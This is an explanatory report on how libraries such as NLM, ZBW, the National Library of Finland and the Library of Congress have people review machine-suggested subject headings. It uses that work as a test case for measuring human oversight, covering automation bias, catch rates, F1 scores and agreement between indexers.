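# Expert review of machine-suggested subject headings as a test of human oversight

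## How subject indexing works and what a reviewer of machine suggestions does

Subject indexing means choosing terms from a fixed list to describe what a document is about. It lets readers find what a library holds on a topic even when authors have used different words for it. People once did all of this work, and it was slow. At the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which indexes biomedical literature in its MEDLINE database, a fully human-indexed article took 145 days on average in fiscal year 2021. NLM reports that software has indexed every MEDLINE journal since April 2022, generally within a day of receiving an article, and that people review part of the output. In other libraries, a person still decides on each term the software proposes. Both arrangements rely on a trained person to notice when the software is wrong.

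Subject indexing is sometimes plainly wrong. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, describes a *Nature Cancer* editorial titled "Tackling Metastasis". Metastasis is the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, but on May 20, 2025 the editorial's MEDLINE record carried the terms *Football* and *Athletic Performance* and no term relating to cancer.

### From a document to a list of terms

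ISO 5963, the international standard for indexing, divides the work into three steps, which Golub describes in *Automatic subject indexing of text*. The indexer determines what the document is about, decides which aspects of that content deserve a term, and translates those aspects into the vocabulary. For the editorial, even the first step requires a reader to see that "tackling" is a figure of speech. NLM's *The MEDLINE Indexing Process*, an archived guide for human indexers, told them to read the title and introduction, scan the body, and index only subjects that the article discusses, not those it merely mentions. By that rule, football would get no term even if the editorial had opened with a line about the sport.

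The fixed list is a controlled vocabulary, which gives each concept one authorized name. MEDLINE uses Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), and many general libraries use the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH). Indexers assign the MeSH term *Myocardial Infarction* to an article that uses only the phrase "heart attacks", so a search on that term finds it alongside articles that use the clinical phrase. According to NLM's *Use of MeSH in Indexing*, indexers generally choose the most specific heading available, so the natural term for the editorial is *Neoplasm Metastasis* ("neoplasm" is a medical word for a tumor) rather than the broader *Neoplasms*.

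These lists can be very long. In *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library*, Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues (2025) count about 1.4 million terms available for indexing in the authority file that German-speaking libraries share. About 84 percent of them are not attached to any item in the library's own collection. Nobody can remember a list this long, which makes machine suggestions attractive but also makes it hard for a reviewer to notice when they omit a suitable term.

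An index record can include a term that does not fit the document or omit one that should be there. The editorial's record has both faults. Because of the term *Football*, the editorial appears in results for people searching for sports medicine, who will discard it. The lack of a cancer term is worse, because a researcher who searches by cancer headings will never see the editorial and will have no sign that anything is missing. A title search for "metastasis" would still find it, but controlled vocabularies exist so that searchers need not guess an author's words.

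A wrong term does less harm when the article also has good ones. Wilson also found the term *Seasons* on an article about the risk of falling after a fracture, presumably because "fall" can mean autumn. The article also had the terms *Aged* and *Fractures, Bone*, so a broad search on falls might still retrieve it. Some fields have less of this protection. The scoping review *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* reports that publications in pharmacy, genetics and allied health were more likely to have few, missing or misassigned terms.

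### How software produces suggestions

Lexical methods match words in the document to terms in the vocabulary. *Annif and Finto AI* (Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, 2022), which describes the National Library of Finland's indexing software, gives the example of a vocabulary that lists "GNP" as another name for *gross national product*, so a document containing either form will produce that term as a candidate. A long document yields many such matches, so the program has to rank them, using clues such as how often a word occurs and where. A lexical method would match "metastasis" in the editorial's title to *Neoplasm Metastasis*. Lexical methods can suggest terms that no indexer has used, but they do poorly when a document never names its subject.

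Associative methods learn from documents that people have already indexed, often hundreds of thousands of them. The program finds words that tend to occur in documents with a given term, whether or not the words mean the same thing as the term. In the Finnish example, "solar power", "smart grids" and "battery technology" all count as evidence for *renewable energy sources*. This can produce errors like the one in the editorial. If "tackling" occurs often in papers about football, a program may treat it as evidence for *Football*. Wilson does not trace how the record got its terms, so this is only a plausible explanation. An associative method also cannot suggest a term that was absent from its training examples, which rules out most of a vocabulary like the German one.

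Since the two approaches fail on different documents, libraries often run both and merge the ranked lists. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of the scores. More complex methods learn from indexed documents how much to rely on each approach.

Prompting a language model is the newest approach. D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 5*, report on a competition to index records from Germany's national library for science and technology. One entry, from the German National Library, gave several language models eight to twelve worked examples and asked for keywords. A separate program then replaced each keyword with the vocabulary term closest in meaning, and another language model scored each resulting term for relevance from 0 to 10. The replacement step matters because, as *Better Recommendations* (2025) stresses, a generated term is of little use in a catalog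 unless it belongs to the controlled vocabulary, and language models readily invent headings that look official. The step also changes the reviewer's job. A reviewer can catch an invented heading by looking it up, but has to know what the document says to judge whether the genuine heading that replaced it fits.

The software may also use less of the document than a person can. NLM's algorithm uses the title, the abstract and details such as the journal's name, whereas NLM's human indexers had the full text. A reviewer who looks only at the title, abstract and suggestions gives up that advantage.

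### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score suggestions against the terms an expert assigned to the same document. Precision is the share of suggested terms that are right, and recall is the share of right terms that the software suggested. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an expert gives the editorial four terms: *Neoplasm Metastasis*, *Antineoplastic Agents* (cancer drugs), *Biomedical Research* and *Humans*. Suppose the software suggests these five:

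| Suggested term | On the expert's list? |
|---|---|
| *Neoplasm Metastasis* | Yes |
| *Biomedical Research* | Yes |
| *Humans* | Yes |
| *Football* | No |
| *Athletic Performance* | No |

Three of the five suggestions are right, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60. The software found three of the expert's four terms, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

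The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. A program therefore cannot get a good score by suggesting hundreds of terms or only one safe term.

A reviewer can raise precision to 1 and F1 to 0.86 in a few seconds by striking out *Football* and *Athletic Performance*, which stand out on the screen. Recall stays at 0.75 until the reviewer adds *Antineoplastic Agents*, which nothing on the screen brings to mind. This difference affects how libraries should set up their software. Most programs give each suggestion a confidence score, and the library sets the minimum score for keeping one. In *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) recommend a strict minimum that favors precision when no one will check the terms, but put recall first when someone will. (XMLC, or extreme multi-label classification,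 means picking a few labels from a very large set.) Putting recall first depends on reviewers removing the extra wrong terms that a lower minimum lets in.

Reviewers still have plenty to do at current levels of accuracy. Poley and colleagues tested their programs on 10,682 German digital publications, with at most seven suggestions for each. The lexical program alone reached an F1 score of 0.24 and the best associative one 0.41. A combination of four programs reached 0.47, with precision of 0.46 and recall of 0.61. On average, more than half of the combination's suggestions for a document were absent from the experts' list, and it missed over a third of the experts' terms. Not every mismatch is a mistake, because indexers disagree among themselves. Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026), in *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, call a single human reference "in some respects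 arbitrary".

In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (2025), replacing the headings a language model invented with real ones raised recall from 0.43 to 0.52 with plain prompting, and from 0.51 to 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. How language models compare with other software depends on the measure. When Kähler and colleagues tested programs on book titles, the best conventionally trained one had an F1 score of 0.47, and a group of language models scored 0.38. But when subject librarians rated how useful each suggestion would be to someone searching the catalog, the language models ranked first among the six methods rated. The test used open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the result probably underestimates what prompting can now do.

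### Four roles for a person

"A human checks the output" can describe quite different jobs. In the lightest use of software, a person chooses from suggested terms, and none enters the record until someone picks it. NLM's indexers have worked this way since 2002, when the library began showing them optional suggestions. Several Finnish universities ask students to choose from suggestions when they upload a thesis, and a librarian may correct the result afterward. An indexer who has read the editorial would not select *Football* and would type in any missing terms.

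When a person corrects a machine's first draft, the software fills in the record, and its terms stand unless the person removes them. NLM, which calls this work curation, tried it in 2011 on 14 journals. A curator may see the same five terms on the screen as an indexer who is choosing from suggestions. But if they are distracted, the indexer leaves out terms that belong in the record, while the curator publishes wrong ones, such as *Football*.

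A library with too many records to review them all can have people correct only selected ones. NLM now directs its reviewers to groups where it expects problems, including articles on genes and proteins, clinical trials, and cases of known ambiguity. Even the best reviewers can correct only the records they are sent. If the software misreads a sporting verb in an editorial's title, for example, a reviewer will see the record only if someone has foreseen that kind of mistake.

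The last role is auditing samples after publication. NLM reviews random sets of records in addition to the selected groups. At the German National Library, experts have rated machine-assigned terms on a sample of 702 publications, from "very useful" to "wrong", and then added the missing terms. An audit can estimate how often the software errs across a whole collection, which none of the other jobs does directly. It corrects very few records by itself, because if a library audits one record in a hundred, the editorial has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being checked. The German library also uses the corrected records as training data for its next programs.

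### Why libraries are a good place to test oversight

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can examine its output and has the authority and means to change it. All four jobs formally meet this definition, but whether they work depends on how often the person finds the system's errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking when the machine flags nothing, in cases where a person would have judged better without it. It could lead a reviewer to keep *Football* because the software suggested it, or to overlook *Neoplasm Metastasis* because the software did not suggest it. A missed error alone does not establish automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the software.

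AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep human supervision reliable when AI output becomes too plentiful or too difficult to check directly. Sending reviewers only the records most likely to contain errors is a modest example that addresses the volume of output.

Libraries suit the study of human oversight partly because their reviewers know the work. According to a 2004 description by NLM's *Bibliographic Services Division*, new indexers needed at least a bachelor's degree in a biomedical science, then took a classroom course and several weeks of on-the-job training. If reviewers like these miss errors, it is unlikely to be because they don't understand the task. Their expertise still has limits. The science and technology library that D'Souza and colleagues describe has 17 subject specialists for 28 disciplines, so some must cover more than one, and it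 adds around 15,000 titles a month.

Libraries also keep records of these reviews. Since 2018, NLM has labeled MEDLINE entries that software indexed, with separate labels for those a person reviewed and those no one did. The "Curated" label shows that someone reviewed the algorithm's terms, but not whether they changed anything. The University of Jyväskylä in Finland keeps a far more informative record, storing the original suggestions for each thesis along with what the student and the librarian decided.

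Mistakes in indexing are also tolerable. A bad heading wastes searchers' time or hides an article, but a later correction undoes most of the damage. An experimenter can therefore let a known error through, which would be hard to defend on a hospital ward. Errors still do some harm, particularly in medicine, where researchers rely on subject headings to gather all the evidence on a treatment.

Most published figures measure the software and don't show how well reviewers judge its suggestions. Suppose two reviewers each keep three of the five suggestions for the editorial. One strikes out *Football* and *Athletic Performance*, while the other, in a hurry, strikes out *Neoplasm Metastasis* and *Humans*. Both have an acceptance rate, the share of suggestions kept, of 60 percent. To tell the two apart, someone has to establish which terms the editorial should have had and compare them with what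 the software suggested and what each reviewer left in the record.

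## What five library systems ask of reviewers and what they record

Experts can work out afterward which terms a document should have had, but by then the software's suggestions may be gone. If a library overwrites them, a researcher can recover them only if someone has kept the same version of the software and it can be rerun. Which library to study therefore depends heavily on what each one saves.

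### National Library of Medicine

The job of NLM's reviewers has changed twice since they first saw machine suggestions. In 2002, the suggestions were optional and came from a program called the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), which matched phrases in an article to medical concepts and borrowed terms from similar articles that people had already indexed. According to *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, some experienced indexers ignored the recommendations or checked them only for major topics they had missed. By 2007, less experienced colleagues appeared to rely on them heavily. Indexers as a whole used 70 to 80 percent of the program's ten highest-ranked recommendations. Like any acceptance rate, this figure cannot show whether the recommendations were good or indexers simply deferred to them.

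In 2011, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) tried using machine-written first drafts of indexing for 14 journals, and by 2015 it had extended the trial to 51. It piloted fully automated indexing in 2019 and applied it to every MEDLINE journal in 2022. In a public briefing in early 2024, NLM staff said that people had been unable to keep up and that the backlog had once exceeded 850,000 articles. Curators now correct some of the automated indexing after it has entered the database, generally within two weeks.

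The National Library of Medicine (NLM) report *MTIX* (2024) says that curators review roughly one-third of articles. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine’s Medical Text Indexer* (2026), a conference talk from June, calls human intervention "occasional". NLM picks most of the reviewed articles by topic or type, so although there are many of them, they are not a fair sample of what the software produces.

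The software that curators correct also changed in 2024. The old program, MTIA, searched the title and abstract for trigger phrases and then applied hundreds of handwritten rules. The word "patients", for example, triggered the term *Humans*, except in veterinary journals. MTIA's successor, MTIX, is a neural network trained on millions of indexed articles. National Library of Medicine staff compared both programs with human indexing on about 32,000 articles. MTIX had slightly higher precision than MTIA (76 percent versus 74) and much higher recall (72 percent versus 49). It also assigns more terms per article, about 13 compared with MTIA's typical seven or eight, which is within the 10 to 15 that human indexers used to apply.

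This probably makes it harder for curators to notice that terms are missing. Anyone used to seeing 13 terms would find a list of seven short and look for what was left out. They are less likely to do so with a list of 13, which looks complete even though, by NLM's own figures, it still lacks more than a quarter of the terms a human indexer would have chosen. A study of NLM's curators should therefore treat records from before and after the spring of 2024 separately.

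The scoping review calls MTIX a convolutional neural network in one place and discusses it under transformer models in another. (A convolutional network detects short patterns of neighboring words, while a transformer relates each word to all the others in a text.) Both descriptions have some basis in NLM's own code. The National Library of Medicine's *MTIX Descriptor Prediction Pipeline* runs three models in sequence. A convolutional network proposes candidate terms, then transformers rank them, first by scoring each one separately and then by considering them together. The US health department's list of its AI systems, HHS's *Medical Text Indexer-NeXt Generation (MTIX) MEDLINE Indexing*, likewise describes "a multi-stage neural text ranking approach". The code dates from 2022, so NLM may have changed details before MTIX went into service.

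The later models can only rank terms that the convolutional network has proposed, so they cannot recover a term it overlooks. MTIX learned from articles that people had indexed between 2007 and 2022, and NLM no longer indexes enough articles by hand to supply examples of terms recently added to MeSH. MTIX therefore assigns those terms by word matching and handwritten rules, as MTIA did. A curator may face errors from both methods in one record.

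NLM's indexing-method field reads "Automated" if nobody reviewed the software's terms and "Curated" if someone did. An empty field means a person did the indexing.

Most of the recent records with an empty field are not examples of unaided human judgment, because indexers could see MTI's recommendations from 2002 onward. NLM introduced the labels only in 2018, so an older record from one of the first-draft journals may have an empty field even though a person corrected a machine draft. Anyone who wants MEDLINE indexing uninfluenced by MTI has to use records from before 2002 or pay indexers to work without it.

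A "Curated" record lists only the current terms, so it does not show what the curator changed. But curation happens after a delay, so someone who saves new MEDLINE records every day can compare many of them before and after curation.

### ZBW

*Automating Subject Indexing at ZBW* (Kasprzik, 2023) describes two parallel operations at ZBW, Germany's national library for economics. In one, subject experts index about 30,000 publications a year with the help of on-screen suggestions. Each suggestion is labeled as machine-made, and the expert can add it to the record by clicking an "add" button once. In the other, software indexes English-language publications on its own when they would otherwise get no terms from ZBW's economics vocabulary. It checks the library's database for new records every hour and writes terms directly into them. By December 2022, about 1.3 million records, roughly a quarter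 of the library's holdings, had terms from the software.

A tired expert who never clicks "add" produces a record with few terms and no machine errors. Finding few wrong terms in ZBW's expert-indexed records would therefore be weak evidence of careful review. A researcher would learn more from missing terms, since experts have to find those themselves.

The two operations overlap for publications that ZBW wants its experts to index. The software often indexes these first, and its terms appear in the public catalog until an expert has indexed the publication. ZBW then hides the machine's terms and compares them with the expert's, mainly to monitor the software's F1 score. When a term appears on both lists, ZBW cannot tell from the comparison whether the expert followed the suggestion or would have chosen the term anyway. Kasprzik acknowledges that the machine's terms may have inspired some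 of the experts' choices.

Comparing lists also doesn't distinguish a slightly too general suggestion from an absurd one. ZBW used to get finer judgments from a review about once a year, in which experts graded the machine's terms for around 1,000 publications on a four-level scale. In early 2022 it added grading to the screen experts use for everyday indexing, so they can now rate each suggestion, and the whole set, as they work.

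The new arrangement produces far more ratings, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about reviewers. First, ZBW strongly encourages ratings but does not require them, so experts may rate mainly the suggestions that are unusually good or bad. Second, the same person accepts a suggestion and grades it, so an economist who does not notice that a term is unsuitable will probably keep it and give it a good grade. The yearly review avoids the second problem if the graders are not the people who indexed the publications.

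Kasprzik's account describes ZBW in early 2023, during a pilot phase that the library planned to end in 2024.

### National Library of Finland

In 2017 the National Library of Finland began building Annif, an open-source toolkit for subject indexing that ZBW also uses. It launched Finto AI, a service based on Annif, in May 2020. A librarian can paste text into a web form and get suggested terms, and other institutions can connect their own software to the service.

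In *AI-Supported Automated Subject Indexing and Metadata Management with Annif and Finto AI*, Schumann and Mergel (2026) describe a librarian using the web form, who reads a summary of the publication and considers which terms might fit before asking Finto AI for suggestions. The suggestions usually repeat what the librarian already had in mind. One interviewee often skips the tool because its suggestions are "guesses" that take time to check, and consults it mainly on unfamiliar subjects, as one might consult a colleague.

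Thinking first gives a librarian something to judge the suggestions against. But this interviewee consults the software most on subjects where it is hardest to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Librarians could easily turn the routine into a small experiment by writing down their terms before opening Finto AI. Comparing these with the final terms would show, for each publication, what they chose alone and what they changed after seeing the suggestions.

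At the University of Jyväskylä, students review the suggestions for their theses first, and a librarian makes a final check. Schumann and Mergel's interviews include arguments for and against having students do this. Few students have done any indexing, and one interviewee would never recommend the tool to beginners. But authors know their own texts, and an interviewee thought that an author would see at once if a term was wrong and could also add what was missing.

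An earlier Finnish test gives some reason for caution about untrained reviewers. Suominen and colleagues report that 48 participants, mainly librarians and information specialists, rated several sets of terms for each of 50 documents without knowing who or what had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best version of Annif usually received about 3. People working without it scored between 3.5 and 4, and professionals did best. Lay people who had Annif's suggestions scored higher than the software but lower than people working without it. The suggestions may have lowered their scores, but unless the same people indexed similar documents both ways, the gap could equally reflect differences between the people in each group.

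Jyväskylä's stored decisions make it possible to trace an error through both checks. Suppose experts examine a set of theses and find 100 wrong terms among the software's suggestions. If students removed 60 and librarians removed 25 of the remaining 40, the students caught 60 percent, the librarians caught 62.5 percent of what reached them, and 15 wrong terms entered the catalog. These percentages don't show whether students and librarians are equally good at catching errors, because the librarians faced only the errors that students had let through, which may have been the hardest to spot. The librarians also saw the students' choices, and may trust a suggested term more when the thesis's author has approved it.

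Schumann and Mergel conclude that the national library's staff can immediately identify mistakes in machine-made records. But one of their interviewees was most concerned about "hidden mistakes" that lead librarians to assign incorrect terms without realizing it. Neither statement includes the share of errors that staff catch, and interviews cannot measure it, because people cannot report errors they failed to notice.

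The Finnish library's use of AI was still partly experimental at the time of the interviews. Interviewees said AI tools were not yet part of its general processes. The library was also testing Annif without any human check.

### Library of Congress

The evidence from the Library of Congress comes from tests, not daily cataloging. In 2022 the Library began a project called Exploring Computational Description to see whether software could help with a backlog of uncataloged ebooks. *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026) describes the first two phases. A contractor trained five models on about 23,000 ebooks and their catalog records, but that was too few. In the second phase it used nearly 120,000 ebooks and built prototype screens for reviewers. About 12 catalogers took part in the testing.

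The Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description* describes a system in which a language model drafts a subject heading and a search program finds the real LCSH headings closest to it in meaning. The cataloger sees these suggestions on screen with confidence levels, picks or rejects them, and can look at how the Library has cataloged related books. Catalogers had asked in interviews for both the confidence levels and the related books.

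In a system with only an "add" button, a cataloger may have considered and turned down an unused suggestion, or never read it. If a library also offers a reject button and stores the clicks, researchers can tell these cases apart and see whether catalogers stop reading toward the bottom of a list.

The Library also asked catalogers to rate subject suggestions as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong. They left about 250 comments on the suggestions they rated wrong. Many of the faults were in the structure of LCSH headings, which often combine several parts. A sample record for the book *TV Socialism* includes the heading *Television broadcasting – Social aspects – Europe, Eastern*. A suggestion might have the right topic but omit the region, name a region that does not cover every place in the book, or put the parts in the wrong order. A cataloger who checks only the first part of a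 heading would miss all three faults.

This structure helps explain why the models did badly on subjects. The Library of Congress's *Exploring Computational Description* reports accuracy of 50 percent or lower for subject headings, compared with around 85 percent for fields such as author and title. Saccucci and Potter (2024), in *Exploring Computational Description*, give 46 percent for subjects in the second phase. Saccucci and Potter (2025), in *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, report up to 99 percent for titles and authors but less than 50 percent for subjects and genres. The Library requires 95 percent accuracy before it will let software work without review.

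In the second phase, accuracy meant the share of predictions that exactly matched the existing catalog record, so a heading that lacked only its region counted as entirely wrong. According to the Library's own presentation, two catalogers often agree on fewer than half of their subject headings. A second expert cataloger would therefore also miss the Library's 95 percent threshold if the Library applied it to exact matches with one cataloger's headings.

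The 46 percent figure may also be too high. Many of the ebooks came from a program that catalogs books before publication, and publishers usually print that catalog data near the front of the book. The Library has asked how far its models relied on those printed entries. If they relied on them heavily, a backlog of ebooks without such entries would be harder than the test. The second-phase figures come mainly from small open models made by the French company Mistral, so they are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would perform.

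The setting is a bigger limitation for a study of oversight, because the catalogers had volunteered and knew their task was to judge the software. Someone asked to look for faults in a new tool is likely to read its suggestions more closely than someone working through the fiftieth record of the day.

The Library planned to try its methods in real cataloging work in a third phase, and to move to BIBFRAME, a newer format for catalog data. *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (Newsroom America, October 2026) describes some of the later work, a "subject assistant" that staff had tested inside the Library's BIBFRAME editor. Staff turned 20.3 million catalog records into lists of numbers so that a program can find the records most similar to a new one. The cataloger can then reuse or adapt the headings on those records.

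According to the Library, this approach cannot produce invented headings, because it draws only on real records. But a real heading from a similar book may be wrong for the book being cataloged, and the assistant will repeat any mistakes in the older records. The October report gives no accuracy figure for the assistant and does not describe how catalogers responded to its suggestions.

### OCLC

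OCLC, a library cooperative, maintains WorldCat, a catalog of hundreds of millions of records from libraries worldwide. It has added machine suggestions to its two cataloging programs, Record Manager and Connexion. According to Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*, catalogers see suggested LCSH headings and classification numbers while they create or edit a record. Each library decides which suggestions its staff see, and the cataloger keeps control of the record.

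Because many libraries use the same software, OCLC could in principle compare reviewers across institutions, which no single library can do. A fair comparison would have to account for each library's settings, since one library's catalogers may see suggestions that another library has turned off. A researcher would also need OCLC's own log of what each cataloger saw and did, because a heading in the finished record looks the same whether a cataloger accepted it or typed it.

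OCLC's arrangement also creates a risk of feedback, because the software bases its suggestions on WorldCat, where catalogers add their finished records. If one cataloger accepts a poor heading, that record can lead the software to suggest the same heading to others. Each cataloger who repeats the mistake would make the heading more common and seem better supported. Training the software on catalogers' clicks would strengthen this effect, unless OCLC could tell considered choices from careless ones.

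### Choosing a system to study

The German National Library differs in that its software adds subject headings to the catalog without human approval. Poley and colleagues describe how the library built this new automatic indexing system on the Finnish toolkit between 2019 and 2022. Because nobody approves the headings before publication, the library's audits of published records don't show how people behave when they must approve suggestions.

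Of the systems in use, Jyväskylä's comes closest to what a study of reviewers needs because it keeps the decisions made at each step, though it covers only theses from one university. MEDLINE is far larger and open to anyone, but an outsider has to capture the machine's terms before a curator changes them.

| System | What remains after a review | What it can show about reviewers | What it cannot show by itself |
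|---|---|---|---|
| NLM, optional suggestions (from 2002) | The indexer's final terms | What indexers produced with suggestions available | What they would have chosen without suggestions |
| NLM, curation of automated indexing | Current terms and the "Curated" label; the machine's terms if someone saved them in time | What curators changed, where both versions exist | Whether a curator considered each term that stayed |
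| ZBW | The machine's terms, the expert's terms and voluntary ratings | Which suggestions match the expert's choices, and how experts grade them | Whether a match came from the suggestion; errors the expert did not notice |
| University of Jyväskylä, using the Finnish software | The suggestions, the student's choices and the librarian's decision | Which suggestions each person kept or removed | How the librarian would have indexed the thesis alone |
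| Library of Congress prototypes | Catalogers' ratings and comments | How catalogers judge suggestions when asked to evaluate them | How closely they would check during routine work |
| OCLC | The finished record; any log of choices is in OCLC's hands | With a log, how acceptance differs between libraries | Without a log, which headings began as suggestions |
| German National Library | Experts' ratings of a sample of published records | How experts grade terms in an audit | Whether people would catch errors before publication |

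## Deciding what counts as an error

A reviewer's catch rate, the share of machine errors that the reviewer corrects, depends on which differences from the experts' records count as errors. Suppose software's suggestions for a batch of books include 100 terms that are not in the experts' records, and a reviewer removes 30 of them. If all 100 are errors, the catch rate is 30 percent. But if 60 of them are sensible terms that the experts happened not to choose, and the reviewer rightly kept all 60, the catch rate is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent.

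### How often indexers disagree

Two trained indexers often choose different terms for the same document, and researchers commonly use two formulas to measure how far they agree. Hooper's measure divides the number of shared terms by the number of distinct terms the two indexers used in total. Rolling's measure divides twice the number of shared terms by the combined length of the two lists. If one indexer assigns five terms, the other assigns four, and three terms are on both lists, agreement is 3/6, or 0.5, by Hooper's measure and 6/9, or about 0.67, by Rolling's.

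Hooper = shared / (A + B − shared) = 3 / (5 + 4 − 3) = 3/6 = 0.50

Rolling = (2 × shared) / (A + B) = 6/9 = 0.67

The same two lists are 50 percent consistent by one formula and 67 percent by the other, so a consistency figure means little unless its author names the formula.

Rolling's measure is the F1 score under another name. If A's list is the software's and B's is the expert's, precision is shared/A, or 3/5, and recall is shared/B, or 3/4. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives:

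F1 = 2 × (shared/A × shared/B) / (shared/A + shared/B) = (2 × shared) / (A + B)

The numbers are the same as in the "Tackling Metastasis" example, where F1 was also 0.67. Software that scores 0.67 against one expert's record therefore agrees with that expert as closely as A agrees with B, but the score does not show who is right where they differ. *Content-Based Quality Estimation for Automatic Subject Indexing of Short Texts* (2018) attributes the popularity of this comparison to the expense of paying people to judge each term.

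Agreement between human indexers varies widely. Golub, Soergel and colleagues (2016), in *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification*, cite a review of 57 consistency studies in which agreement ranged from 4 to 84 percent and exceeded 50 percent in only 18. Indexers tend to agree on a document's main subject, but they agree less as they add more terms or more specific ones, and when the vocabulary is large. High agreement doesn't prove that the indexing is good, because indexers can all make the same mistake.

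In *LCSHBench*, Tang (2026) made a much larger comparison, using the Library of Congress Subject Headings that the Columbia, Harvard and Princeton libraries had given to the same 465,187 works. He compared full headings, and then only the part before the first dash, which he calls the concept. For *Television broadcasting – Social aspects – Europe, Eastern*, the concept is *Television broadcasting*.

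| Agreement among the three libraries | Full headings | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sets | 39.4% | 49.8% |
| At least one shared by all three | 80.7% | 93.3% |
| None shared by any two | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Median consistency (Hooper's measure, extended to three lists) | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Tang concludes that catalogers largely agree on what a book is about but differ in how they express it. The evidence supports the claim about expression well, but the claim about agreement is probably somewhat too strong, because the 93.3 percent figure requires only one concept in common, and the libraries gave each book between two and three headings on average. Cutting a heading at the first dash can also hide a real disagreement. *United States – History* and *United States – Foreign relations* would count as the same concept, though few readers would want books on both.

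Copying may also have raised the figures, since libraries often import each other's records. About one in seven of the works (67,624) had records from three different cataloging agencies. Tang reports that agreement on concepts was only four or five points lower for these works. But he compares them with an overall figure of 81.4 percent, while elsewhere he gives 93.3 percent for the same measure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

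Even with these doubts, the data give a useful benchmark for a second human opinion. Where two of the libraries agreed on a heading, the third had also assigned it 86.9 percent of the time, so a competent cataloger left out about one in eight headings that two others had assigned. Each library's headings are public. They cover about 1.29 million works that at least two of the libraries cataloged, according to Hugging Face's *LCSHBench v1.0*, so anyone planning a study can check how much catalogers differ on comparable books.

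### Existing records

The easiest standard to obtain is a library's existing records. Most published F1 scores rely on them because they are readily available and allow tests on thousands of documents, but the records contain errors of their own.

Golub, Suominen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Dewey Decimal Classification of Swedish library metadata using Annif software*, checked the existing records for 60 books in Sweden's national catalog. The Dewey system gives most books a single number for their main subject. Two senior librarians, working as a team, judged this number wrong for seven of the 54 books that had one. The other six books had no number, so the existing records would have been a faulty standard for 13 of the 60 books.

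*Automatic annotation of multilingual text collections with a conceptual thesaurus* reports an older result of the same kind. Professional indexers judged a mixture of human and machine terms without knowing which were which. They accepted only 74 percent of the human terms on English texts and 84 percent on Spanish ones. The paper treats these figures as the highest scores its software could reasonably reach. Part of the gap between the two languages arose because one judge was more generous than the other.

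Records also reflect each library's policy. If a general history of France has a chapter on taxation, a library that indexes minor topics would want a term for it, while one that indexes only main subjects would call that term a mistake. A study that uses another library's records will count such differences as errors. And if the people who made the records had seen software suggestions, as MEDLINE's indexers had from 2002, the records may repeat the software's mistakes.

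### A panel's consensus

Golub and colleagues recommend building a better standard by hand. A library chooses three subject areas and draws at least 20 documents at random from each. Two professional indexers, two subject experts and two ordinary users index every document. Someone then merges their terms with the software's into one list per document. Finally, two senior indexers, preferably joined by two users, remove the wrong terms and add any that are missing.

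This takes a lot of work, since 60 documents can require 360 separate lists of terms before the senior indexers start. According to the framework, fewer than 20 documents per subject would leave too much to chance, but no known research shows how many are enough. The framework also acknowledges that a panel's agreement relies on the convenient but false assumption that each document has one best set of terms for every reader.

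They mention a less laborious option: start from an existing standard and have experts examine only the terms on which it and the software disagree. This works for comparing programs, but it could ruin a study of reviewers. When a reviewer overlooks a wrong suggestion, the term stays in the finished record, so the record agrees with the software. If the finished records serve as the standard, a panel that examines only disagreements will never see the errors the reviewer missed.

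The choice of panelists also matters. The Swedish librarians and three library students judged the software's three suggestions for each of the 60 books and agreed 62 percent of the time. The librarians rated 36 suggestions correct. Two of the students rated 62 and 57 correct, and the third only 31. For *Shostakovich changed my life*, the software suggested a number for music therapy, which a student thought was probably right. The librarians rejected it because, under Dewey's rules, the book's main subject was Shostakovich. The student's choice might well help a reader interested in music therapy, but it breaks the rules the library's catalogers are supposed to follow.

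The judges did not necessarily have the books. They worked from titles and whatever they could find on booksellers' websites, and one student complained that this was sometimes too little to go on. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from a lack of information. A panel whose judgments are the standard for assessing other people's work should have the full text.

### Graded ratings

Experts can also rate terms on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. In the Finnish blind test, a 2019 workshop, the 48 participants saw an average of more than ten sets of terms per document and scored each set for overall quality, meaningfulness and coverage. They weren't told whether a set came from software or a professional, because knowing might have led them to mark the software down on principle or assume that the professional's terms must be right. Suominen and colleagues report that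 even the human indexers scored no more than about 4 out of 5, so a full 5 is an unrealistic target.

A score for a whole set of terms does not identify the bad ones, but workshop participants could also reject individual terms. Suominen, Lehtinen and Inkinen (2021) report in *Automated subject indexing with Annif and Finto AI* that participants rejected significantly more of the best program's terms than of the human indexers'. These rejections are more useful than the average scores for studying reviewers, because reviewers also decide term by term.

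ZBW's former yearly review covered about 1,000 publications, far more than a panel like the Swedish one could handle and enough to compare one year with the next. But experts who only grade the machine's suggestions will not record the terms it missed. The German National Library avoids this in its audits by asking experts to add missing terms after rating the suggested ones.

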